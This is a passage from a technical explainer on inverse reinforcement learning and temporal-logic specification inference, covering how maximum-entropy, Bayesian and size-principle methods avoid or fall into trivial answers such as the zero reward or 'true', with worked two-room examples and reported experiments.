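Restricting the reward to states removes most of this freedom. If the agent earns R(A) or R(B) for being in a room, the policy above requires R(A) − R(B) = ln 11/0.9 ≈ 2.66, and only a constant remains unknown. Cao and colleagues link two states if the agent can move to either of them from the same state. They show that in a deterministic environment, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states. This condition fails in a building where every move from the ground floor leads upstairs and every move from upstairs leads back down. Adding c to the reward on the ground floor and subtracting c/γ upstairs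 then does not change behaviour.

Observing a second agent with the same reward can also help. If the two agents' discount factors or environments differ in the right way, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, even when it depends on both state and action. Unlike in Amin and Singh's setting, the observer can also recover the scale and rule out the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences behaves in a recognisable way. But recovering the scale requires knowing λ. Otherwise, a demonstrator with weak preferences and a small λ behaves the same as one with strong preferences and a large λ.

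Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may change during a run, which makes the ambiguity larger. They choose among the rewards that fit the policy by assuming a simple structure, in one of two ways:

- The reward changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the run and extends each interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain it. This finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time.
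- The rewards at different times are mixtures of as few underlying features as possible. This means minimising the rank of a matrix with one column per time step. Since that is hard to do directly, they minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

The zero reward has no changes and a rank of 0, so either criterion would select it if it were a candidate. It is excluded here because every candidate must reproduce the demonstrator's policy under the entropy model. The same preference for simple answers returned the zero reward in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but it is safe when this requirement rules that reward out.

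This protection weakens when the learner has to estimate the policy from recorded runs. Shehab and colleagues then accept any reward that fits within an error margin. On a 5 × 5 grid with runs of 50 steps and five true changes of reward, the algorithm found all five changes when it was given the exact policy, and also when it estimated the policy from 8 million runs. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. If the margin were wide enough to include the random policy, the zero reward would also fit, and both criteria would select it.

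Their low-rank method did well in a test of transfer. The researchers learned rewards on an open grid and used them on two new grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" cells that were hard to leave. They scored each resulting policy by the log likelihood of runs from the true optimal policy, so higher numbers are better:

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
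|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Maximum entropy with an unchanging reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The learners had the demonstrator's exact policy on the open grid. The result therefore shows that learners can use the low-rank assumption to pick a useful reward from the feasible ones, but it does not show that a realistic number of demonstrations would be enough.

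### The formula version

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply the same principle to formulas. Their model has one feature, the formula's 0/1 reward. Let p be the rate at which the demonstrator satisfies the formula and q the random satisfaction probability. The derivation is short:

1. With only one feature, the model can treat traces differently only according to whether they satisfy the formula. It therefore multiplies the random probability of every satisfying trace by one factor, and that of every other trace by another.
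2. The satisfying traces have a total probability of q under the random policy and must have a total of p under the model, so their factor is p/q. The factor for the rest is (1 − p)/(1 − q).
3. If N demonstrations satisfy the formula at rate p, their log likelihood exceeds that under random behaviour by

N × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two satisfaction rates, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when p = q and positive otherwise. The learner estimates p as the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula.

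Since every trace satisfies "true", both p and q are 1 and its score is 0. "False" also scores 0, because both rates are 0. If all the demonstrations satisfy a formula, the score per demonstration is simply ln(1/q), which is higher for formulas that random behaviour rarely satisfies. The table shows the scores for the four AAA runs, and for the same runs with the last step of one changed to B:

| Formula | q | Score per demonstration, four AAA | Score per demonstration, three AAA and one AAB |
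|---|---|---|---|
| G A | 1/8 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 | 1.03 |
| A and X A | 1/4 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 1.39 |
| A | 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 |
| F A | 7/8 | ln(8/7) ≈ 0.13 | 0.13 |
| true | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With four clean runs, the total score of G A is 4 × ln 8 = ln 4,096, which matches the 1 in 4,096 chance that random behaviour produces these runs.

A formula can also score highest when one of the demonstrations violates it. After the slip, G A still scores higher than A, F A and "true". But if "A and X A" is among the candidates, it now scores highest, and the learner infers that the last step doesn't matter. With so few runs, the score can't show whether the violation was a slip or something the task allows.

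The KL divergence alone does not distinguish a formula from its negation. "Not G A" holds in 7/8 of random runs and in none of the demonstrations, so its divergence is ln 8, the same as for "G A". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator satisfies the task at least as often as random behaviour would, and set the score to 0 when p is below q.

The reward version contains the same calculation. In the two-room example with one slip, the best reward improves the log likelihood over the zero reward by 12 times the KL divergence between 11/12 and 1/2, which is 4.88. But the reward version compares steps while the formula version compares whole runs, so the formula version can find a pattern in two runs of AAA and two of BBB, where the reward version returned zero. The formula "(G A) or (G B)", meaning "stay in one room throughout", holds in all four runs and in a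 quarter of random ones, so it scores ln 4 per demonstration.

When the demonstrator never fails, the fitted weight grows without limit in both versions. A reward learner has to return that weight, but a formula learner returns only the formula, whose score stays finite.

### Searching from "false" to "true"

Calculating q can be expensive because it requires adding up the probabilities of all satisfying traces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce the number of calculations by arranging the candidates in a lattice, with "false" at the bottom, "true" at the top, and a path upwards from each formula to the weaker formulas it implies. In the two-room example one such path is

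false → G A → A → F A → true.

Moving up a path, neither q nor the number of satisfied demonstrations can fall. Among formulas on the path that hold in the same demonstrations, the lowest has the smallest q and therefore the best score. The search uses this fact as follows:

1. Start with "false" as the current answer and a best score of 0.
2. Visit the formulas level by level, moving upwards.
3. Skip a formula if one directly below it holds in the same number of demonstrations.
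4. Otherwise calculate q and the score. Replace the current answer only if the new score is strictly higher than the best one so far.

With four runs of AAA, the number of demonstrations that satisfy the formula rises from 0 to 4 at G A and stays at 4, so the search calculates q for G A and skips A, F A and "true". With three runs of AAA and one of AAB, the number rises at G A and again at A, so the search calculates q for both formulas and keeps G A.

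The search starts from "false", which scores 0, and replaces it only with a formula that scores strictly higher. "True" also scores 0, so it can never win, and the search returns "false" if no formula has a positive score. For example, if eight demonstrations contain each of the eight traces once, every formula holds in the demonstrations exactly as often as in random runs, so all the scores are 0. The search then returns "false", which every demonstration violates, even though "true" would describe this demonstrator well. A designer should therefore interpret "false" as a sign that the search found no task, or start the search from "true" instead.

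The experiment used the grid with lava and water from the researchers' robot example. The robot started with the requirements to recharge and avoid lava, and five demonstrations were meant to teach it the rule about drying off. Each of the 930 candidates combined the known requirements with one possible extra rule. The search took about 95 seconds and calculated q for 172 candidates (18%), at an average of 0.4 seconds each. It returned exactly the intended rule.

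The method avoided the trivial answer, which in this setting would have been an extra rule that adds nothing. But the evidence is limited to one task, and the researchers chose a grammar that could express the correct rule briefly. The result is better evidence of how fast the search runs than of how often it finds the right formula.

### Learning from failed runs

The formula score comes from the ordinary maximum entropy principle, so it has the same problem with chance as the reward version. It also multiplies the probability of every trace that violates the formula by the same factor, (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is below 1 whenever the demonstrator is better than random. Every failed run therefore counts against the task, however hard the demonstrator was trying.

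Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use causal entropy instead. Their agent earns θ at the end of a run if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and it chooses each action by the three equations above. A higher θ makes the agent satisfy the formula more often, so the learner adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the demonstrator's. The likelihood then depends on which actions the demonstrator chose and how much each one improved the chance of success.

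One run shows the difference. An agent tried to reach a yellow tile without touching a red one and failed because it slipped. Both models assumed a success rate of 0.9. The older model ranked each half of the correct task below "true", and the whole task last. The causal model made the whole task more than three times as likely as "true" or either half alone.

Their main experiment has six unlabelled demonstrations on a grid where the agent slips to the left once in 32 moves. The task combines the same three rules, with a limit of ten steps. In one of the runs the agent keeps slipping and doesn't dry off in time. For "true", the model predicts uniformly random actions, and the scores are log likelihoods relative to that:

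| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| avoid lava, recharge and do not recharge while wet | 27 |
| recharge and do not recharge while wet | 15 |
| recharge | 5 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| true | 0 |
| avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava | −22 |

The full task clearly scores highest despite the failed run, but "true" scores higher than three formulas that are correct parts of the task. Under the older score, a formula that every demonstration satisfies cannot score lower than "true", because ln(1/q) is never negative. "True" probably scores higher here because an agent that only had to avoid lava would take great care not to slip into it, while one that also has to recharge in ten steps will accept some risk. A learner that built up the task one rule at a time, keeping a rule only if it beat "true", could therefore discard the lava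 rule before reaching the correct combination that includes it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored only these eight formulas. They left open how to choose candidates and how to set prior probabilities, which they considered essential for avoiding overfitting.

### Inventing negative examples

The 2021 follow-up takes up the problem of choosing candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, search through finite automata, of which there are infinitely many. Their method, DISS, repeats three steps:

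1. It samples a small automaton that agrees with a list of labelled traces. The list is empty at first.
2. It calculates how surprising the demonstrations are if this automaton is the task. Surprise is minus the logarithm of their probability under the causal entropy model.
3. It finds a trace whose label, if reversed, would probably make the demonstrations less surprising, and adds that trace to the list with the reversed label.

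When the list is empty, the smallest automata that fit accept either every trace or none. The third step moves the search away from them. In the main example, an agent slips into the water and then detours to a drying tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising, because a direct path to the charger was available. DISS therefore marks the direct path as a negative example, even though nobody labelled it, because the agent's decision not to take it is evidence that it was not allowed.

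The search looks for a low value of

size of the automaton + θ × surprise.

Here θ is the weight of the surprise, not the payoff for success. A small θ favours formulas that are too simple. If size is counted in symbols and the demonstrator never fails, G A has a lower total than A in the two-room example only when θ is above about 0.18. "True" has a higher total than A at any positive θ, since both have one symbol and A makes the demonstrations less surprising. The experiments used θ = 1.

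In one experiment, DISS was given a single unfinished demonstration and the prior knowledge that the agent had to recharge and avoid lava, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the other, it was given two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task, and it learned both the rule about drying off and that lava ends any chance of success. DISS found probable automata in far fewer iterations than a search through automata in order of size or a version of DISS that chose at random where to deviate from the demonstrations. The gain in running time was smaller. In the experiment with two demonstrations, DISS took 542 seconds, while the other two methods took 617 and 764.

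The learned automata did not match the true task exactly. They differed partly on traces that the agent could hardly produce on that grid within the 15 steps allowed, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence about those traces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of demonstrations. For example, demonstrations on a grid without lava cannot show that the agent is supposed to avoid lava.

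## Bayesian inference of rewards and of formulas

A Bayesian learner gives every candidate answer a probability and updates these probabilities when it sees demonstrations. For a hypothesis h and demonstrations D, Bayes' rule is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the learner sees any demonstrations. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(h | D), is the posterior. P(D) is the same for all hypotheses, so comparing two of them requires only the likelihood times the prior for each.

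Many priors favour simple hypotheses, and a preference for simplicity led other learners to the zero reward and "true". Whether Bayesian inference also leads to them depends mostly on the likelihood.

### Ramachandran and Amir's posterior

The first Bayesian method for learning rewards came from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward, not exploring, and that its policy does not change over time. The recorded choices are then independent once the reward is fixed, and each has the likelihood

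P(sᵢ, aᵢ | R) = exp(α Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Zᵢ.

Q* is the Q-value when the agent acts optimally after the recorded action. The number α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the best action becomes almost certain. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the choices by the prior gives the posterior

P(R | D) = (1/Z′) exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) P(R).

Of the two Zs, only Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim write it as the sum of exp(αQ*(sᵢ, a)) over all actions a, which makes the likelihood a softmax of the Q-values. This sum depends on the reward, so unlike a constant such as P(D), it does not cancel when the learner compares two rewards.

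Ramachandran and Amir's compact formula does not show this difference, and their proof that the posterior can be sampled quickly omits Zᵢ along with the constants. Without Zᵢ, no reward could have a higher likelihood than a constant reward of R_max, the highest allowed value, because no Q-value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ) and every action reaches that bound under the constant reward. With Zᵢ, raising all the Q-values in a state by the same amount multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so making a constant reward larger does not raise its likelihood.

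They suggest four priors, each applied to every state separately:

| Prior | Density at reward r | Position of the zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | the same from −R_max to R_max | level with every other allowed reward |
| Normal | proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) | at the peak |
| Laplace | proportional to exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | at the peak |
| Beta | highest at 0 and at R_max | at one of several peaks |

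The normal and Laplace priors suit problems where most states have negligible rewards. The Beta prior suits planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. It peaks at every reward function that assigns each state either 0 or R_max, including the two constant functions.

### Three likelihoods for the same twelve choices

The four runs of AAA contain twelve choices, all "go left". How well the zero reward explains them depends on which likelihood the learner uses.

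One option is a likelihood of 1 if every action was optimal and 0 otherwise. The zero reward then has the same likelihood as every other reward in the feasible set, and the posterior is the prior restricted to that set. If R(A) and R(B) have independent normal priors centred at 0, the most probable reward is zero for both rooms. The posterior is the same after four thousand runs of AAA as after four.

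This rule does not give a probability distribution over actions, because both actions are optimal under the zero reward, so each gets a 1 and the total is 2. Dividing the probability equally among the optimal actions corrects this. Going left has probability 1/2 under the zero reward and 1 under any reward with R(A) above R(B). The likelihood of the twelve choices is therefore (1/2)¹² = 1/4,096 under the zero reward and 1 under those with R(A) above R(B).

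The equal split has two weaknesses. First, it ignores how much better room A is, so a difference of 0.001 explains the choices as well as a difference of 1. A prior that peaks at zero then pulls the inferred reward arbitrarily close to zero, but not to zero. Second, and more seriously, if the demonstrator goes right just once, every reward that differs between the two rooms has likelihood 0. Only the constant rewards remain possible, and their likelihood is still 1/4,096.

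The softmax allows for slips. In the three-step example without discounting, the Q-values of the two actions differ by R(A) − R(B) at every step. Multiplying this difference by α gives the scaled Q-gap, which determines the likelihood:

| Scaled Q-gap | Probability of going left | Likelihood of 12 left | Likelihood of 11 left, 1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.023 | 0.0086 |
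| 2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.015 |

The first row is the zero reward, which again gives the twelve choices a probability of 1/4,096. A reward with a gap of 2 makes them about 890 times as probable, and it still fits much better than the zero reward if one choice is a slip. The first row also applies to all other trivial rewards, including the potential-based ones, because they give every action in a state the same Q-value.

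The zero reward does badly here because it is compatible with any behaviour. It spreads its probability over all possible behaviours, which leaves little for what the demonstrator actually did.

### What the prior can still do

A strong enough prior can outweigh the likelihood. For the most probable reward, a normal prior acts as a squared penalty and a Laplace prior acts as the L1 penalty in Ng and Russell's program. With α = 1 and a Laplace prior, the most probable reward for the twelve choices is zero if σ is 1/12 or less, which matches the penalty weight of 6 in the maximum entropy version. But at σ = 1/12, a fifth run of AAA makes the most probable reward nonzero, and enough further runs would do the same for any fixed σ. In Ng and Russell's program for a known policy, the value of λ at which the reward becomes zero does not depend on the number of runs.

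Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The penalties match, but the remaining terms of the two objectives differ when the softmax is written out in full. Ng and Russell's term keeps rising in proportion to the demonstrator's advantage, while the log of the softmax likelihood levels off at 0 as the actions become certain. In the two-room example, the solution to Ng and Russell's program jumps from zero to the largest allowed rewards, while the Bayesian version also has solutions in between.

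Returning only the most probable reward discards most of the information in the posterior. With α = 1 and a standard normal prior for each room, the posterior probability that the demonstrator prefers room B is about 0.02%. The probability that the two rooms are worth exactly the same is 0 regardless of the demonstrations, because a continuous prior gives every exact value a probability of 0, even the value at its peak.

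To take "no preference" seriously, a learner must therefore give it a probability of its own. Suppose the prior puts 50% on the zero reward and spreads the other 50% according to the standard normal prior. After twelve moves to the left, the odds against zero are about 200 to 1. This is less than 890 to 1 because the learner averages over all the gaps the prior allows, including those that fit the moves poorly. After six moves to the left and six to the right, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favour of zero. The zero reward is then a sensible conclusion, since the demonstrator looks indifferent between the rooms.

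### The most probable reward or the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir choose a single reward by averaging over the posterior. They prove that the optimal policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss of value if the posterior is right. Their sampling program, PolicyWalk, estimates the average by moving through the space of rewards in small random steps. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk with a uniform prior came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

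Choi and Kim point out that the set of rewards fitting a policy includes constant rewards, which they call degenerate. They prefer the most probable reward to the average because the average also counts rewards that contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states with two actions, one that moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and one that returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, so the best policy always tries to move right. Even when the normal priors are centred on the true values, the optimal policy for the average reward takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, while the most probable reward gives the correct action in every state.

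They also tested both estimates on grids with 10 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The most probable reward led to a better policy than the average reward in seven of the eight comparisons. On the smallest problem with the true normal prior, for example, the policy for the most probable reward lost 0.16 in value, while the policy for the average reward lost 2.21.

The same experiments measured the distance between the learned and true reward weights, but this distance is a poor test on its own. The true weights were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1. On the smallest problem, which has 36 weights, the zero reward would be about 1.9 from the true weights on average. The methods with a uniform prior had distances of 3.0 to 6.1, so the zero reward would have scored better than all of them on this measure, even though it gives an agent no guidance.

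Using the most probable reward makes the choice of likelihood more important. When the likelihood only checks for optimality, the most probable reward in the two-room example is zero, but the average is about 0.56 for room A and −0.56 for room B. Choi and Kim show how this matters for older methods by rewriting them as searches for the most probable reward, with a likelihood proportional to exp(βf) for some measure of fit f. For four of these methods, their formulas have the following consequences when the demonstrator always goes left and the recorded runs cover the whole horizon:

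| Method | Measure of fit f | Prior | Result for the zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, recorded runs | demonstrator's value minus the best possible value | uniform | ties with every reward that fits |
| Maximum margin planning without its loss function | the same difference, sometimes squared | normal | wins |
| Policy matching | squared distance between predicted and observed action probabilities | uniform | loses |
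| Maximum entropy | log likelihood of the runs | uniform | loses |

The first two methods measure how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value, and no demonstrator falls short under the zero reward. The normal prior then breaks the tie in favour of zero. The last two methods compare predicted behaviour with observed behaviour, so they penalise a reward that predicts random behaviour.

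### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk is slow because it has to work out optimal behaviour again whenever a new reward changes the optimal policy. ValueWalk, a sampler from Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works in the other direction. It proposes a table of Q-values and calculates the reward from it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)].

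It then calculates the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the reward. On a grid with 144 states, it took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, while PolicyWalk took 246 seconds.

Trivial rewards are easy to recognise in this form because they come from tables in which all actions in a state have the same Q-value. The sampler can propose such a table, but the softmax then gives every action the same probability, so consistent demonstrations lower its posterior probability.

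ValueWalk's results also show an ambiguity that the softmax does not remove. In a test on a 3 × 3 grid, the demonstrator went to a corner that ended the run and had a true reward of 10. The prior was normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The posterior allowed positive rewards for the corner, and mildly negative ones only if other states had negative rewards too. The demonstrator may have gone to the corner for its reward, or just to avoid negative rewards elsewhere.

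Sampling is still too slow for large problems, so Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit an approximate distribution over Q-values instead. They note that adding a constant to the Q-values does not change the likelihood, so their model has to represent how the Q-values vary together. On 100 random grids, each with five short demonstrations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier approximate method.

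The policies from these grids were scored by their return, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100. An agent that was given the zero reward and broke ties at random would therefore score 0. Using average rewards, the new method scored 70.8 and ValueWalk scored 75.4, but AVRIL scored −22.2, which shows that a learner can avoid the zero reward and still do worse than it would have with it.

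Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a similar likelihood and a standard normal prior for the reward weights. Their sampler proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts it with probability

min(1, prior ratio × likelihood ratio).

In the two-room example, a move from the zero reward to R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1 has a prior ratio of about 0.37, because the new reward is further from the prior's peak. The likelihood ratio is about 890. The product of the two ratios is well above 1, so the sampler would always accept this move and would accept the reverse move only about 0.3% of the time.

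Their method also handles demonstrators who want different things. With two runs of AAA and two of BBB, the best single reward is zero for both rooms, which gives the runs a likelihood of 1/4,096. If the learner sorts the runs into two groups and gives each group a reward that favors its own room by 2, the likelihood is again 0.22. In their test with 20 runs from two kinds of demonstrator, the sampler sorted every run correctly.

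The evidence that it learned the two rewards is weaker. Katupilla and Lakshminath say that the irrelevant features received weights near zero, as they should under a prior centred at zero when the demonstrations do not support them. But when all the weight vectors were scaled to length 1, the average distance between the learned and true weights was 1.355. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.414 apart, so by this measure the learned weights were nearly perpendicular to the true ones.

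### The size principle

An optimality check for rewards corresponds to checking only whether each demonstration satisfies a formula. "True" then ties with every other formula that all the demonstrations satisfy. Spreading probability over actions corresponds to the size principle, which Tenenbaum used in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* to explain how people learn a concept from a few positive examples.

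In his experiment, people saw some numbers that a hidden rule accepted and judged which other numbers it would accept. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they overwhelmingly chose the powers of two, although "even numbers" and many other rules also fit. Tenenbaum assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a hypothesis h allows |h| numbers, n examples that fit it have the likelihood

P(D | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ.

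There are six powers of two between 2 and 100, so four examples have a likelihood of 1/6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. The likelihood is 1 in 6.25 million for the 50 even numbers and 1 in 100 million for "any number from 1 to 100", which corresponds to "true" in this game. Each further example increases the advantage of the smaller set.

Tenenbaum compared this model with a simpler one that keeps the prior but only checks whether the examples fit each hypothesis. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's judgments and the simpler one for 74%. The simpler model matched people's judgments well after one example but did not reproduce how they narrowed their guesses after several.

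The simpler likelihood is appropriate when the task has no influence on which runs appear, for example when a machine generates runs at random and a teacher marks each one as acceptable or not. An acceptable run then gives no extra support to a strict formula. The size principle is applied to demonstrations because a demonstrator chooses what to do based on the task. This argument is weaker if the demonstrator repeats a favourite way of doing the task, because four identical runs may reflect habit more than a strict rule.

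### Bayesian inference of formulas

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), apply these ideas to temporal logic. Their candidates join three kinds of clause with "and":

- A condition must always hold, such as staying clear of a threat.
- A subtask must be completed at some point if it is possible, such as visiting a place that no threat blocks.
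- One subtask must not be completed before another.

The designer supplies the possible conditions and subtasks, and the learner infers which clauses belong to the task. If the learner includes no clauses, the formula is "true".

The prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. It has three versions, which order the subtasks differently. Prior 1 puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, prior 2 divides them into separate sequences, and prior 3 arranges them in trees, where each subtask must come before those below it. These priors favour long formulas, whereas the normal and Laplace priors for rewards favour small rewards. With five threats and four places to visit, the probability of including no clause of the first two kinds is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. Prior 1 excludes "true" completely because it always imposes an order.

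Shah and colleagues then compare two likelihoods. The complexity-independent one is 1 − ε for a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε for one that does not. The complexity-based one depends on the number of clauses, N. Each clause can be true or false, so there are 2ᴺ combinations, and a run that satisfies the whole formula has only one of them, with every clause true. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses, the ratio of their likelihoods is

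2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

Each extra clause therefore doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula, while a demonstration that violates the formula gets a small fixed likelihood. "True" has no clauses, so it has the lowest likelihood among formulas that fit all the demonstrations.

The first test used the five threats and the four places that the agent had to visit in a fixed order. The complexity-based likelihood was better at finding the full task. With the other likelihood, the posterior favoured what Shah and colleagues call "simple, non-informative formulas", and more demonstrations did not narrow the set of candidates.

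This follows from their prior, which includes each clause with probability 0.8. Suppose the demonstrations have settled the order, leaving nine clauses to include or leave out. If all the formulas that fit have the same likelihood, the probability of the full task stays at 0.8⁹, or 13%, however many demonstrations follow. The other 87% goes to formulas that leave out at least one clause. With the complexity-based likelihood, five demonstrations multiply the odds for each clause by 2⁵ = 32, from 4 to 128, and the probability of the full task rises to about 93%.

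In the second test, three of five places had to be visited in a set order and the other two could be visited at any time. With ten or more demonstrations, the correct formula was among the five most probable. An earlier method, which also needed negative examples, found none of the intended rules with a limit of three clauses and did not finish within 24 hours with a limit of five.

### Setting a dinner table

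For a real task, Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a table. The demonstrators placed up to eight pieces and had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece. The large plate had to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl.

Success was measured as the number of clauses that the learned and true formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. This similarity was above 90% both here and in the simulated tests. The formula "true" would score 0 because it has no clauses, whereas some measures used for rewards give credit for a trivial answer.

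With prior 2, the learner identified the correct task. With prior 3 and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. People had followed this order in 67 of the 71 demonstrations, probably out of habit. The true task has twelve clauses if every ordered pair counts separately, so a formula with one extra clause has a similarity of 12/13, or 92%. A formula can therefore score high and still contain a rule that would make a robot reject a properly set table.

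This is the opposite mistake from returning "true", and the size principle makes it more likely. Every run with the fork first counted in favour of the extra rule, and the penalty for the four exceptions was too small to remove it. Prior 3 also contributed, since it favours longer sequences and prior 2 did not produce the rule from the same recordings. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, warn that learning directly from demonstrations can lead to policies with too many constraints. Their robot carries out a run it is unsure about and asks the teacher whether it was acceptable. Here, the teacher's answer to a run with the spoon placed first would settle whether the fork must come first.

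Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extended the model to negative examples. The number of clauses makes little difference for a run that the teacher rejects, because a formula with N clauses can be violated in 2ᴺ − 1 of the 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, which is nearly all of them when N is large. A negative example counts against every formula that accepts the run, including "true".

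### Counting clauses and counting traces

Counting clauses is a rough substitute for counting traces. In the two-room example, G A and F A have one clause each, so the complexity-based likelihood does not distinguish them, although G A allows one trace and F A allows seven. A redundant clause also raises the likelihood. "G A and F A" means the same as G A, but its second clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration. G (A or B) allows all eight traces, just as "true" does, yet after four demonstrations it is 16 times as likely as "true". The templates limit this problem but do not remove it. If the designer lists a threat that the agent could never reach, the learner will probably include a rule about avoiding it.

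In a small example we can count the traces themselves and apply Tenenbaum's rule exactly. Give each formula a uniform distribution over the traces that satisfy it. A formula with k traces gives each of them probability 1/k, so four demonstrations that satisfy it have likelihood 1/k⁴:

| Formula | Traces | Likelihood of four AAA | Three AAA and one AAB, allowing for slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| G A | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
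| A and X A | 2 | 1/16 | 0.041 |
| A | 4 | 1/256 | 0.0026 |
| F A | 7 | 1/2,401 | 0.00027 |
| true | 8 | 1/4,096 | 0.00024 |

The formula "true" has a likelihood of 1/4,096, the same as the zero reward, because both predict the same behaviour. Under the zero reward, each of the twelve choices has probability 1/2, which gives a likelihood of 1/2¹². Under "true", each of the four runs is one of eight equally likely traces, which gives 1/8⁴, the same number. This equality depends on every state having two actions and on moves never failing.

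For four clean runs, the entropy-based score gives the same ratio of 4,096 between G A and "true". A Bayesian learner multiplies this ratio by the prior odds. If the prior halves a formula's probability for each extra symbol, "true" starts out twice as probable as G A, but a single demonstration reverses this because it multiplies the odds in favour of G A by 8. If the prior favoured "true" by a million to one, the learner would need seven demonstrations to prefer G A.

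The last column of the table has to allow for slips, because otherwise a single run of AAB would give G A a likelihood of 0, just as, under the equal split, one move to the right ruled out every reward that prefers room A. Here each formula other than "true" puts 90% of its probability on the traces that satisfy it and spreads the other 10% over the traces that violate it. Every trace satisfies "true", so it still gives each trace a probability of 1/8.

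Shah and colleagues' complexity-independent likelihood also allows for slips, but it does not divide by the number of traces. A probability distribution over the eight traces has to add up to 1. With ε = 0.1, "true" gives each trace 0.9, for a total of 7.2, while G A gives one trace 0.9 and the other seven 0.1 each, for a total of 1.6. The optimality check has the same error, since it gave two actions a probability of 1 each. In both cases, the trivial answer gains the most because it allows the most behaviour.

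## Choosing the formula that allows the fewest traces

The size principle favours formulas that allow few traces, but it uses probabilities, so the learner has to assume something about how the demonstrator chooses its runs. A learner can also apply the preference directly, by comparing the languages of the formulas that fit the demonstrations and preferring smaller ones. The language of a formula is the set of traces that satisfy it. "True" has the largest language, so the learner prefers any formula that fits the demonstrations and excludes at least one trace. This comparison needs no random policy, transition probabilities or prior.

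### Gold's theorem and the subset principle

Gold's 1967 theorem explains why learning from positive examples alone is hard. In Gold's model, a learner receives traces from an unknown language one at a time, in any order, and every trace in the language appears at least once. After each trace the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

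Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose runs in the two-room example can have any number of steps. Let L₁ contain only A, let L₂ contain A and AA, let L₃ contain A, AA and AAA, and so on. Let L∞ contain every trace that stays in room A, however long. Now take any learner that succeeds on all the finite languages:

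1. Show it the trace A repeatedly until it guesses L₁. It must do so eventually, or it would fail on L₁.
2. Show it AA repeatedly until it guesses L₂, for the same reason.
3. Continue with AAA, AAAA and so on.

Every trace in L∞ appears in this sequence, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails to learn L∞. Temporal logic can express all of these languages. For example, L∞ is the language of G A, and L₃ is the language of "G A, and there is no fourth step".

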